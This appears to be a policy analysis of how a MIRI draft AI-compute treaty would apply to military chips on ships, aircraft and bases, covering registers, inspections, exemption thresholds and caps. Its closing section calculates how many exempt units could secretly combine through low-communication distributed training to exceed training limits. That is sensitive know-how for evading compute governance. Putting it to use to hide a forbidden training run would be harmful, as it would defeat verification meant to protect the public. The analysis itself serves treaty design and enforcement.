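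A cloud company can profit from field computing as well as from the data centres that field computing might replace. Amazon, whose buildings Iran hit, has since entered a venture with the defence company Anduril to bring mobile data centres close to the front, according to Novelly (2026), in *Anduril and Amazon's mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*.

### Revealing a unit's position

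A state could still try to declare chips that stay in the field. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body would receive the location of every covered set of chips and pass it unfiltered to the United States and China. The register would not be public, but the American and Chinese militaries would each be revealing the locations of their deployed chips to their main rival.

The danger of declaring a unit's location depends on how fast the unit moves. A destroyer travelling at 25 knots (46 kilometres per hour) can be anywhere within 556 kilometres of its last position after twelve hours, an area of nearly a million square kilometres, so a position that old is of little use for aiming a missile. If states reported ships' positions often enough for inspectors to find them, an enemy with the same reports could find them too. A forward base that stays in one valley for three months is more exposed,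 because its entry in the register would remain accurate enough for an enemy to attack it.

Rivals already know a good deal about where military units are, because satellites photograph ports and airfields and large bases are hard to hide. States have also agreed to share more sensitive locations. Scher and colleagues cite a classified agreement under the 1991 START I treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic arms. Declaring a destroyer's position would therefore reveal little while it is in its home port, and the objection to doing so is strongest when the ship is at sea and trying not to be found.

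Two other provisions would increase military resistance. One bars deliberate concealment that prevents other states from checking compliance by satellite or other remote means. Applied strictly, it could forbid a camouflage net over a command post that holds a set of chips covered by the agreement. The other allows military force as a last resort, including to seize or destroy AI hardware. Destroying hardware aboard a warship would mean attacking the ship.

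### A destroyer, a forward base and an aircraft

Suppose a destroyer, a forward base and a large surveillance aircraft each carry 24 H100s in three servers. Sets of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer would be exempt from most of the duties that follow. The draft does not define a facility, so the declared facility could be either a fixed address, such as the ship's home port, or the ship itself.

The first duty is to keep a register of covered chips. Each state must list their location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where available, and update the list at least every 90 days. All three units could supply most of this, since crews rarely replace servers during a deployment and a technician could copy the serial numbers before departure, but location is harder to report. At a steady 15 knots, a ship covers 60,000 kilometres in 90 days, one and a half times the distance around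 the Earth. The register could give its home port instead, but inspectors would then know who was responsible for the chips and not where they were. The same is true of an aircraft and its home airfield. An entry for the forward base would be accurate as long as the base stayed put, but that is also when disclosing its location would be most dangerous.

States must also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips and wait for the Technical Body's approval. If the declared facility is the home port, every voyage is arguably a transfer, and a navy would have to announce its sailings two weeks ahead. The United States and China could each veto the Technical Body's decisions, so each could in principle keep the other's ships in port. The draft presumes approval for transfers between its members, but that may not reassure a captain in a crisis. The notice period would be even harder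 to meet for aircraft, because a crew may fly several missions in two weeks and plan each one only a day or so ahead.

A state may report an emergency transfer afterwards if it moved the chips for safety or security reasons. Most urgent military movements could qualify for this exception. Commanders would welcome this, but inspectors would learn of the most important movements only after they had happened. Treating the ship itself as the declared facility avoids this problem because the chips never leave it, but inspectors then have to reach a facility that moves.

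Declared facilities must be open to physical inspection. The draft suggests, as an example that negotiators could change, that inspectors should be able to reach each one within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A destroyer 2,000 kilometres from the nearest such airport is beyond the range of most helicopters, and a boat travelling at 20 knots would take more than two days to reach it. The aircraft is the easiest of the three to reach because it has to land regularly, though perhaps at a military airfield far from any civilian airport. A forward base might be only a few hours' drive away, but the road might be under fire.

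Continuous on-site verification of how the chips are used would be the most intrusive duty. The draft lists several possible methods, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared computations to check the declarations. Inspectors on a ship would share its corridors and dining area with the crew, and would learn about the ship's routines even without trying. With one post per ship and eight-hour shifts, a fleet of 300 ships would need 900 inspectors at sea. The surveillance aircraft might have no spare seat. Rerunning the computations would require the ship's AI models and some of its sensor data, which are probably more secret than the chips.

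The Technical Body could choose to rely on instruments instead, but if it decides that it cannot verify what the chips are doing, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. The possible methods also include equipment that lets the Executive Council disable chips remotely. Because the Council decides by consensus, China could not use this against an American ship on its own. The American navy would still have to accept a device on board that responds to signals from outside the navy, which a hacker might learn to imitate.

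The draft requires the nation in which a suspected site is present to give inspectors access within 24 hours of the Executive Council calling for a challenge inspection. A forward base abroad is in its host's territory, but the state that runs the base may refuse to let inspectors in. A destroyer on the high seas is not in any nation. Under the law of the sea, only its flag state has jurisdiction over it, and the draft's wording does not mention flag states. Scher and colleagues modelled the provision on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers any place under a member's "jurisdiction or control", and copying those words would close this gap.

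Distance would still make inspection difficult. While inspectors wait for access, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it, but these measures depend on the site staying in place. In 24 hours, a destroyer at 15 knots moves about 670 kilometres, and an aircraft that refuels in the air can fly almost to the other side of the world.

Military fears about these inspections are nevertheless somewhat exaggerated for the United States and China. The Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so these two states, unlike others, could each block inspections of their own ships. For their navies, the provision is more likely to be too weak than too intrusive. A limit of 20 inspections a year also applies to each state's territory, but it is unclear whether inspections of ships at sea would count towards it.

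The draft does not address chips lost in combat. States may not destroy AI chips without oversight, and a broken chip counts as working until the Technical Body certifies its destruction. Soldiers abandoning a forward base would normally destroy equipment that the enemy could use, with no time to summon an inspector. If a ship sank in deep water, nobody could confirm which chips went down with it. Even if every platform had complied fully until the day it was lost, a state could report chips as lost in battle and keep them as an undeclared stock.

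### Lighter checks at sensitive sites

The draft's only concession to armed forces is to allow lighter checks at sensitive sites. The Technical Body may vary its methods based on how sensitive a facility is for national security and how likely its owner is to use it for AI, and it could set stricter security rules for inspectors who enter. Scher and colleagues warn that unequal treatment could weaken the agreement if other members saw it as unfair.

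Monitoring could work well for a classified data centre on an army base. Because the building stays in one place, inspectors can count the chips once, seal the racks, and put instruments on the power supply and the few cables that carry data in and out. They can return at intervals to check the seals. Satellite images can reveal an extension to the building or a new power line. Scher and colleagues doubt that measurements from outside would be enough on their own, so they would combine them with cameras, devices on the chips or inspectors. Negotiators can choose among these for a fixed building and decide how close foreigners may come.

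The same instruments are harder to use on a destroyer. The ship's generators power the radar and many other systems as well as the AI chips, so a meter on the main supply would reveal little about the chips. A meter on the servers would be more useful, but its record of when they were busy could also show when the ship was tracking something. Data leave the ship by radio, so any instrument that reports continuously has to transmit even when the captain may want radio silence. Checks designed for moving platforms might avoid some of these problems, but the draft does not describe any.

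The concession for sensitive sites would still spare a ship resident foreign inspectors, which may be the duty its navy would resist most. But it is in the article on verifying how chips are used, so it would not remove the requirements in the article on consolidation, which cover the register, notice of transfers and the use of a declared facility. A secret data centre can meet those requirements because its location is usually less sensitive than what happens inside, whereas a destroyer at sea also needs to keep its location secret.

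Changing this would not necessarily require a new treaty. The Technical Body may revise definitions and methods under the article on consolidation, subject to an American or Chinese veto. It could perhaps define a ship as a facility with its own reporting rules. If the change affected the article's purpose, the Executive Council would have to adopt an amendment. In both cases, the United States and China would have to accept the same rule for each other's fleets.

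## What size threshold would exempt deployed compute

A ship whose AI chips fell below the exemption threshold could keep them outside declared facilities, so it would not need special rules. The MIRI draft sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, the capacity of two eight-chip H100 servers. That would exempt a single drone or vehicle, but one full server of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips would put a destroyer over the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit their limits on training and to spare hobbyists, and they do not discuss ships or aircraft in their notes on it.

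### The covered chip cluster

In the draft, a covered chip cluster is a set of chips above the threshold, meaning that it exceeds either a speed limit or a memory limit. The speed limit is 16 × 989 = 15,824 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 253,184 on the scale that multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. The memory limit is 1,280 GB, the capacity of 16 H100s with 80 GB each.

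Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower. They added the memory limit to make it harder to spread a forbidden training run over many small sites. Most of their examples of covered clusters are data-centre machines, including Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and all supercomputers.

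The wording has a small gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents. The definition covers sets greater than 16, while the article that grants the exemption describes exempt sets as having less than 16. A ship with two eight-chip H100 servers has exactly 16, so it is neither covered nor clearly exempt. If the definition takes priority, the ship is exempt.

Even a clear exemption would leave a navy with some duties. The requirements to give notice of transfers and to destroy chips only under supervision apply to "AI chips", without the word "covered", so read literally they extend to a single spare module.

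New chips are a bigger problem. Under the draft's article on production, inspectors would track every new AI chip until its owner installs it in a declared covered cluster. Read literally, this means no new chip could reach an exempt drone or ship, so armed forces would have to rely on the chips they already had. This is probably unintended, since states are also expected to monitor ordinary sales of loose chips. Even so, an army that loses drones every week would need the wording changed so that it could replace them.

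### The arithmetic behind 16

The number comes mainly from how long a cluster would need to reach the limits on training. On the assumptions already described (8-bit numbers and half of the theoretical output), 16 H100s deliver 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. Dividing 10^22 by that rate gives about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. The same calculation gives the times for other sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP (report and approval needed) | Time to 10^23 FLOP (limit on further training of existing models) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (limit on all training) |
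|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 183 days |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |

Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. A ship would probably take longer, because the crew cannot use the chips for normal work during training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls a 730-day run unprecedentedly long and suggests that somebody might detect it.

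But the two years apply only to training a new model from scratch. An exempt cluster could reach the limit on further training of existing models in 73 days, and naval deployments often last six months or more. The threshold would have to be 1.6 H100-equivalents for this to take two years as well, which would allow a ship to carry one H100 but not two. The paper does not discuss this mismatch, though it matters for armed forces, which are more likely to adapt a published model than to train one from scratch.

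They give three other reasons for a threshold of 16. First, it is plausibly low enough to stop AI from advancing if research into better algorithms is also banned. Second, very few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Third, a lower threshold would be increasingly difficult to enforce because smaller clusters are harder to find. The second reason hardly applies to armed forces, since $500,000 would add little to the cost of a warship.

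### What each platform could carry

The definition gives very different results for speed and memory when applied to the military systems described earlier. The table adds servers with NVIDIA's newer H200 and B300 chips, because a navy buying equipment now would be more likely to choose these than the H100. The last two columns show how many identical units could be in the same place without forming a covered cluster.

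| Unit | H100-equivalents by speed | H100-equivalents by memory | Exempt units if only speed counted | Exempt units under both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skydio X10D drone, if it has the strongest Orin module | 0.07 | 0.8 | 229 | 20 |
| Vehicle computer with one Jetson T5000 | 0.26 | 1.6 | 61 | 10 |
| Server with eight H100s | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Server with eight H200s | 8 | 14.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Server with eight B300s | 18.2 | 28.8 | 0 | 0 |
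| Saitech rack, if each of its ten servers held four H100s | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The Warhorse server is left out because its published description gives the chip family but not the number of chips. The Saitech rack would be exempt if each server had one H100, for a total of 10, but not if each had two.

A single B300 server exceeds the threshold. The B300 belongs to the same generation as the chips in the Naval Postgraduate School's computer. NVIDIA rates an eight-chip server at about 18,000 trillion non-sparse operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 18.2 H100-equivalents (18,000 ÷ 989). The server would score about 27 H100-equivalents on 4-bit numbers, at which the chip is disproportionately fast. The draft does not specify which number length to use when the scores differ. The server also exceeds the memory limit, since eight chips with 288 GB each have 2,304 GB, almost twice what is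 allowed.

Removing some of the chips would bring the server under the threshold. Seven B300s would meet the limit on 16-bit speed, but only four would also meet the limit on memory. The number of chips the exemption covers therefore falls with each generation, from 16 H100s to nine H200s to four B300s.

The H100 is still a reasonable unit of measurement. IFP, an American think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H100's generation. But as navies replace their servers with more powerful ones, an exemption that now covers two servers will cover only half of one.

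Whether the small modules are exempt depends almost entirely on whether memory shared by the GPU and the main processor counts. If it does, 11 vehicle computers in one shed are a covered cluster. If it doesn't, the limit is 61. The draft describes memory as less important than speed, so negotiators could reasonably exclude shared memory, or give it less weight, without allowing much more training.

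### Ships, fleets and depots

Suppose a destroyer has two racks of 16 H100s each, in different compartments. The navy might argue that these are two exempt sets, but the draft would presumably treat them like servers in one building and count them together. Cutting the cable between the racks would not change this, because chips in the same place count together even if they aren't connected. This is sensible, since the crew could reconnect the racks in an afternoon.

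A carrier group is harder to classify. Suppose a carrier and five escorts each have one eight-chip H100 server, for a total of 48 H100-equivalents. The ships are kilometres apart, and radio links between them would rarely carry 25 gigabits per second. The servers would still form one cluster if they were networked to perform work together. Navies already combine radar data from several ships into one picture, and if AI models on all six ships did this jointly, the servers would seem to meet that condition. If each ship analysed its own data and sent only the results, they probably would not. An operator could therefore turn the group into a covered cluster by changing a software setting, without moving any chips.

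Ships can also form a cluster by accident. Three destroyers moored side by side, each with one such server, have 24 H100-equivalents in what is arguably the same place. They would be exempt at sea but covered in port. Negotiators could avoid this by treating each ship as a separate place and combining their compute only when the ships share computing work.

The limit on links causes a similar problem on land, because the draft adds up the capacity of all links between host machines. Suppose 100 vehicles each have a Jetson T5000 and one radio link of 300 megabits per second. Their combined capacity is 30 gigabits per second, which exceeds the limit of 25 even though each link is far below it. Since the vehicles also total 26 H100-equivalents by speed, they would form a covered cluster even if they never shared any computing. A limit on each link would suit such a unit better, but it would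 also make it easier to build a cluster from many slow connections.

Spare parts count too, because the draft's definition does not require chips to be switched on. A depot with 11 spare T5000 modules exceeds the memory limit, and one with 62 also exceeds the speed limit. This matters little for a depot at home, since the army could declare the building and inspectors could seal the boxes. But unused modules in the hold of a supply ship would raise all the difficulties of a covered cluster at sea.

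The draft also bars a state from combining or networking exempt chips into a covered cluster, rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring, or breaking up a covered cluster so that it no longer counts as one. Once the agreement was in force, the last rule would stop a navy from splitting a 24-chip set of three servers between two ships. Read strictly, it would also stop the navy from sending one of the servers to a declared facility and keeping the other two on board, even though this would put more chips under inspection. The ban on rotation would be hard to apply to forces that move constantly, because inspectors would have to show that a ship changed its servers to defeat monitoring and not for repairs.

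### Is 16 the right number?

Some critics think a threshold of 16 H100s is a bit too low. The largest training runs had reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the draft appeared. At 16-bit precision and 50 percent utilization, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10^15 operations per second, so they would need nearly 2,000 years to match such a run. The threshold could be raised to about 64 H100s, and matching the run would still take about 50 years after a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The critics add that 16 H100s have too little memory to train a frontier model.

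Using 8-bit numbers would halve these times, to about 1,000 years for 16 H100s. But the main disagreement is about which training run an agreement should prevent. The draft forbids training above 10^24 FLOP, a limit 500 times smaller than the critics' example, and 64 H100s would reach it in six months. The memory limit does not rule out such a run either. Standard training methods keep about 16 bytes in memory per parameter, so 1,280 GB is enough for a model with about 80 billion parameters. A model that size is much smaller than the largest ones but plausible for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

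The right number therefore depends on the limit on training. If a run at the limit should always take two years, the exemption threshold rises and falls in proportion:

| Limit on training | Threshold at which a forbidden run takes two years |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI draft) | 16 H100-equivalents |
| 10^25 FLOP (at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk) | 160 H100-equivalents |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (the critics' comparison) | 8,000 H100-equivalents |

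At a threshold of 160, a destroyer could carry eight B300 servers if compute were measured by speed, or five if it were measured by memory and the memory limit rose in proportion. At 8,000, the agreement would cover hardly any deployed unit. Armed forces that want a generous exemption therefore have a strong interest in a high limit on training, even though that limit is a question of how dangerous AI models are, not of what ships carry.

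MIRI defends the low limit by pointing out that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need. It compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. It also accepts that 10^24 is a gamble, because that amount might already be enough. Someone who believes that current frontier models are far from dangerous will find both the limit and the threshold too strict, and arithmetic cannot resolve that disagreement.

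Others suggest a lower threshold. Scher and colleagues write that it might need to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, and would leave that decision to the Technical Body. The treaty text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets the threshold at 16 in its definitions (Article II), with no limit on memory. According to a footnote, 16 is "likely still safe for some time yet" and is twice the limit that the book mentions as clearly safe, which implies that the book's limit is 8.

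Neither source presents its number as very precise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, says its writers are not policymakers and not well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses that need further study.

A threshold of 8 would double the time a forbidden run takes, to four years. If the memory limit fell in proportion, to 640 GB, a ship could keep one eight-chip H100 server but not one with H200s, and a vehicle depot could hold five T5000 modules instead of ten. Almost every current data-centre server would then have to leave the fleet.

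The main argument against a lower threshold is that inspectors could not find the clusters. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easy it would be to find sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect it to be quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that even a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable", and that it gave monitorability little weight.

Finding small military clusters would be harder still. Satellite images and electricity data are of no use at 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues rate four methods as very useful for checks by foreign governments at this size: mandatory reporting, chip supply tracking, black market monitoring and whistleblower programmes. Reporting depends on the navy's honesty, and monitoring the black market would reveal little about a navy that buys its servers openly. Lowering the threshold would not make the other two methods, supply tracking and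 whistleblower programmes, any more effective.

A lower threshold would thus restrict honest states more without making cheating much easier to discover. It would still have some value, because even a single server on a ship would be a clear violation that a whistleblower could report. With a higher threshold of 100 H100-equivalents, inspectors could concentrate on clusters they had some chance of finding, but a cluster on a ship could complete a forbidden run in four months.

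A compromise would be to start with a high threshold and lower it later. The draft's notes discuss applying the rule to clusters in stages, largest first, while intelligence services improve their methods, but say this could give states more time to hide chips. A starting threshold of 100 would exempt almost every ship and aircraft during the first stage and give their owners time to design equipment that meets the final limit.

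### Why the number would not stay at 16

Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less protective each year. At the threefold annual improvement mentioned earlier, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 3.3 × 10^23 next year, and 16 H100s could train it in eight months instead of two years. To keep the training time at two years, the threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two, and 0.6 after three.

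After three years and nine months, a threshold as protective as today's would fall below 0.26 H100-equivalents, the compute of a single Jetson T5000, so it would no longer exempt one such vehicle computer.

The decline could be faster. MIRI reports that newer data suggest a trend well above threefold a year, though it had not yet published the analysis. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would immediately lower the threshold needed for the same protection from 16 to 2.2.

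Meanwhile, the chips in the field are clearly getting faster. The T5000 is 3.7 times as fast as the strongest Orin module, which NVIDIA released about three years earlier. If speed kept growing at that rate, about 55 percent a year, the strongest module would reach the falling threshold after about two years and eight months. Two products are a weak basis for estimating that rate.

MIRI imagined an agreement taking effect one to two years after its proposal. If algorithmic progress did not slow before then, a threshold of 16 when the agreement took effect would be about as protective as a threshold of 48 to 144 at the time of the proposal.

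The draft aims to stop the trend by restricting research on better training algorithms and on faster or more efficient AI chips. If both restrictions worked perfectly, the threshold of 16 would remain as protective as on the day they took effect. Vehicle modules would also stop improving, and armed forces would have to accept that nobody could design a better chip for their next drone. If some of this research continued anyway, the Technical Body would have to choose between lowering the threshold and accepting more risk.

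The draft makes the threshold easy to lower. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change the size of a covered cluster immediately, and the change would last 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it for longer. The 120 days for gathering chips run from the agreement's entry into force, and the draft provides no comparable period after a later change. A destroyer could leave port with an exempt server and be in breach a week later, with months of its deployment left. A workable rule would at least let ships and aircraft finish their voyage or mission before having to comply.

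Lowering the threshold also cannot work indefinitely. Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring them morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. If 10^20 FLOP were enough for a dangerous system, one H100 could train it in 28 hours and a T5000 in less than five days. A threshold low enough to prevent this would leave an army no useful AI chips to deploy.

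### Limits per unit, per chip or per nation

The draft's threshold applies to each unit, meaning a set of chips in one place or on one network. It directly restricts what one ship could do alone and lets the ship's owner choose any mix of chips below the limit. But it requires a definition of a unit, which causes the problems with compartments, harbours and depots. It also doesn't limit the total, so a navy with 300 ships could keep 4,800 exempt H100-equivalents at sea. How dangerous that total is depends on whether many separate units could train one model together.

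A per-chip limit would exempt any number of chips below a certain performance. For example, a limit of 0.5 H100-equivalents, measured by speed, would exempt all Jetson modules and require every H100, H200 and B300 to be in a declared facility. Inspectors could apply the limit at the factory from the model number, without asking where a chip was going or what it would be installed alongside. Drones and vehicles would need no further checks. American export controls already work partly this way. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that changed how officials review licences to sell chips of the H200's class to China.

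A per-chip limit ignores quantity, so an army could legally put 10,000 T5000 modules, equivalent to 2,600 H100s, in one warehouse. The same limit would be too strict for ships that need to run a large model, because even one data-centre chip would exceed it and dozens of small modules are a poor substitute.

Scher and colleagues point out that large amounts of fast stacked memory distinguish current AI chips from other chips. A threshold based on this memory instead of speed would exempt Jetson modules, which have none. But it would also exempt some NVIDIA workstation cards that use ordinary graphics memory and have about half the speed of an H100.

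A national cap would limit the total number of exempt chips a state holds, however it distributes them. Negotiators would not have to decide whether two racks are one cluster, and a navy could put 16 H100-equivalents on one ship and none on another without disclosing which ship had them. Several arms control treaties have capped national totals of weapons.

A recent American export rule caps sales of H200 chips to China at 50 percent of the volume sold in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that this would allow about 900,000 H200-equivalents. That many chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 20 minutes, so a cap for an AI agreement would have to be thousands of times smaller. It would also have to be a fixed number, because a percentage of sales grows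 with the market.

A national cap alone could not realistically be small enough to make a forbidden run impractical. For a run of 10^24 FLOP to take two years on all of a state's exempt chips combined, the cap would have to be 16 H100-equivalents. The US Army's order for 2,500 X10D drones alone amounts to roughly 20 to 175 H100-equivalents. A cap of 2,400, enough for one H100 server on each of 300 ships, would allow the same run in five days if the navy brought all the servers together. Without a limit per unit, the rules would allow the navy to do this in one building.

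A national cap is also the hardest of the three limits to check, because inspectors would need a count of every exempt chip, including those at sea. Under the draft's broad definition of an AI chip, that count would include the chips in soldiers' phones.

The three limits could compensate for each other's weaknesses. A low limit per chip would exclude phones and most drones from the count. A limit per unit would stop a single ship or base from training a forbidden model, and a national cap would restrict how much compute a state could gather if it decided to break out of the agreement. The MIRI draft includes only parts of this scheme. It would require monitoring of sales only above one H100-equivalent, which in effect exempts small modules, and it would let the Executive Council limit annual AI chip production. But it sets no cap on the total number of chips outside declared facilities.

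Under an equal total cap of 1,600 H100-equivalents, a navy with 100 large ships could give each of them 16, while a navy with 300 could give each only about 5. The larger navy would ask for a cap in proportion to its fleet, and its rival would reply that a forbidden training run needs the same number of chips whoever owns them.

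## Whether many small units could train a large model

A navy with 100 ships, each carrying an exempt cluster of 16 H100-equivalents, would have 1,600 in all. In one building, that many chips could train a model at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a week. Spread across 100 ships, they would have to communicate over satellite links thousands of times slower than the cables in a data centre. The draft clearly forbids training a model across the ships in this way, but recent training methods have made it much more practical.

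### What the draft forbids

The draft counts chips working together over a network as one cluster, however far apart they are. The chips on a hundred ships training one model would therefore form a single covered cluster of 1,600 H100-equivalents, and all of them would have to be in declared facilities. The draft also explicitly bars states from using exempt chips for prohibited training.

Enforcement is the weak point, as MIRI acknowledged in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). An inspector who finds one exempt cluster cannot tell from its size whether it is linked to others. MIRI added the draft's memory limit after one of its researchers simulated training spread over many small sites. It estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites. The memory limit makes no difference for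 ships with H100s, because 16 H100s reach both limits together.

If anything, the wording is too broad, because it also covers small training jobs by honest users. Suppose 30 ships, each with eight H100s, retrain a small sonar model on their own recordings and average the results once a month. This might take 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the reporting threshold for states. Yet the ships would count as a covered cluster of 240 H100-equivalents because they work together over a network. Negotiators could exempt joint training below that threshold, but inspectors would then need a way to count the operations, because small and large joint runs exchange the same kind of data.

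### Why training normally needs fast links

Developers usually speed up training through data parallelism, in which each of many groups of chips has a copy of the same model. Each group works through different examples and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then average their results, apply the same change to every copy and start on the next batch of examples. Without the averaging, the copies would become different models.

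In a data centre, the chips exchange these updates several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. This requires very fast links. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers. A survey, *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), compares data-centre networks of more than 400 gigabits per second with links of under 10 gigabits per second between scattered machines. A Starlink terminal sends 10 to 30 megabits per second, hundreds of times slower than a 10-gigabit link.

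*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) shows how a slow link leaves chips idle. If a group takes 4 seconds to process a batch and averaging takes 1 more second, the chips work 80 percent of the time. If averaging takes 60 seconds, as it might over the internet, they work for 4 seconds out of every 64, or 6.25 percent of the time.

The research organisation Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) in this way would take 5,000 years over a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. The training would need about 235,000 updates, and each would take eight days to transmit. If each exchange had to finish within ten minutes, the largest model that could be trained would have about 600 million parameters.

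### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues published a training method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps without contacting the others, then sends only the change in its parameters since the last exchange. A second optimisation procedure averages these changes, uses the average to update the shared model in one large step, and returns the updated model to every site.

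In the example from Kryś and colleagues, 500 steps take about 33 minutes and the exchange still takes one minute, so the chips now work more than 97 percent of the time on the same link.

Developers can also shrink each exchange by sending each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training, which avoids much of the delay.

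The drawback is that each copy trains for a while without the others' updates, so some of the work is wasted. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If that pattern continued, producing an equally good model would take about 2.5 times as much computation at 100 sites as at one data centre, and about six times as much at 10,000 sites.

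This estimate extrapolates far beyond a result from eight sites, and the actual loss could be larger or smaller. Kryś and colleagues interpret the same research more optimistically, stressing that the method works better as models grow and that it beat ordinary training in some settings.

Two training methods published in 2026 deal with links and machines that fail, which matters more to a navy than average speed. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the sites don't wait for one another, and a central program merges their contributions as they arrive. The models were comparable to ones from standard training even when the researchers deliberately caused continuous hardware failures. *SPICE* (2026) uses no central program. Each site exchanges a small part of its parameters with a few partners, which can change from round to round. Training kept most of its speed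 through severe temporary slowdowns. Neither paper reports a test on ships or military radios, where a link may disappear for days.

### The largest published runs

The American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on GPUs on different continents. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so the chips were training for 84 percent of the time. Epoch AI lists it among the largest distributed training runs as of the end of 2025, along with an 8-billion-parameter model from Pluralis Research and a 40-billion-parameter one from Nous Research. The three runs used from about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, for INTELLECT-1, to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the MIRI draft would have required a state to report and monitor all three but would not have banned any.

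The early models were unimpressive for their size. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a centrally trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the smaller model had used a similar amount of computation, so the slow links may have reduced INTELLECT-1's capability only slightly.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, which its developers trained over ordinary internet connections with participants who could join and leave freely. They found it broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar scale. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) processed, so a 72-billion-parameter model passes 10^24 FLOP after about 2.3 trillion tokens, a little over twice as many as INTELLECT-1 was trained on.

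Epoch AI estimated the effective speed of the network behind this model at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second in December 2025. At that rate, the network would perform 10^24 FLOP in 13 days. The hundred ships would reach at most 1.58 × 10^18 FLOP per second, less than twice the network's speed, so the fleet would not need to operate at a scale far beyond anything published.

A navy would have an easier job than these projects in some ways. Kryś and colleagues distinguish "distributed" training, which one organisation coordinates, from "decentralised" training by a community with nobody in charge. A navy's training would be distributed, so it could install identical servers on every ship and would not have to check whether anonymous participants were submitting false results. But its communication links would be worse, and its servers would also be needed for other work.

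Large companies distribute training for a different reason, to spread their demand for electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, whereas the chips on the hundred ships would draw 1.1 megawatts in total. Companies' ability to link a few enormous data centres with dedicated fibre is therefore weak evidence about whether ships could train a large model together. The training runs over ordinary internet connections are better evidence.

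### A hundred ships

The table uses the same assumptions as before (8-bit numbers and half of the chips' theoretical output). "Perfectly combined" means that training is no slower because the units are separate.

| Exempt units | Total H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP, perfectly combined | 10^24 FLOP at 10 percent of that rate | 5 × 10^26 FLOP, perfectly combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clusters of 16 | 1,600 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 10 years |
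| 300 ships with 8 each | 2,400 | 4.9 days | 49 days | 6.7 years |
| 10,000 vehicles with a quarter each | 2,500 | 4.7 days | 47 days | 6.4 years |

A rough estimate for the hundred ships comes out close to the ten percent allowance for difficulty. Each ship has just enough memory to train a model with 80 billion parameters, so it can hold a complete copy, and the ships only need to exchange changes to the model.

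At 8 bits per parameter, one set of changes is 640 gigabits, which a Starlink terminal sending 30 megabits per second would need six hours to upload. Epoch AI describes a method in which sites send only a quarter of the changes, at 4 bits each. That would cut the upload to about 80 gigabits, or 44 minutes. If the ships trained for 38 minutes between exchanges, as INTELLECT-1's sites did, and stopped while sending, their chips would be busy 46 percent of the time. Using more terminals or sending during training would raise that share. Longer gaps between exchanges would also raise it, but would leave few exchanges in such a short run, with only 28 in a week if the gaps were six hours.

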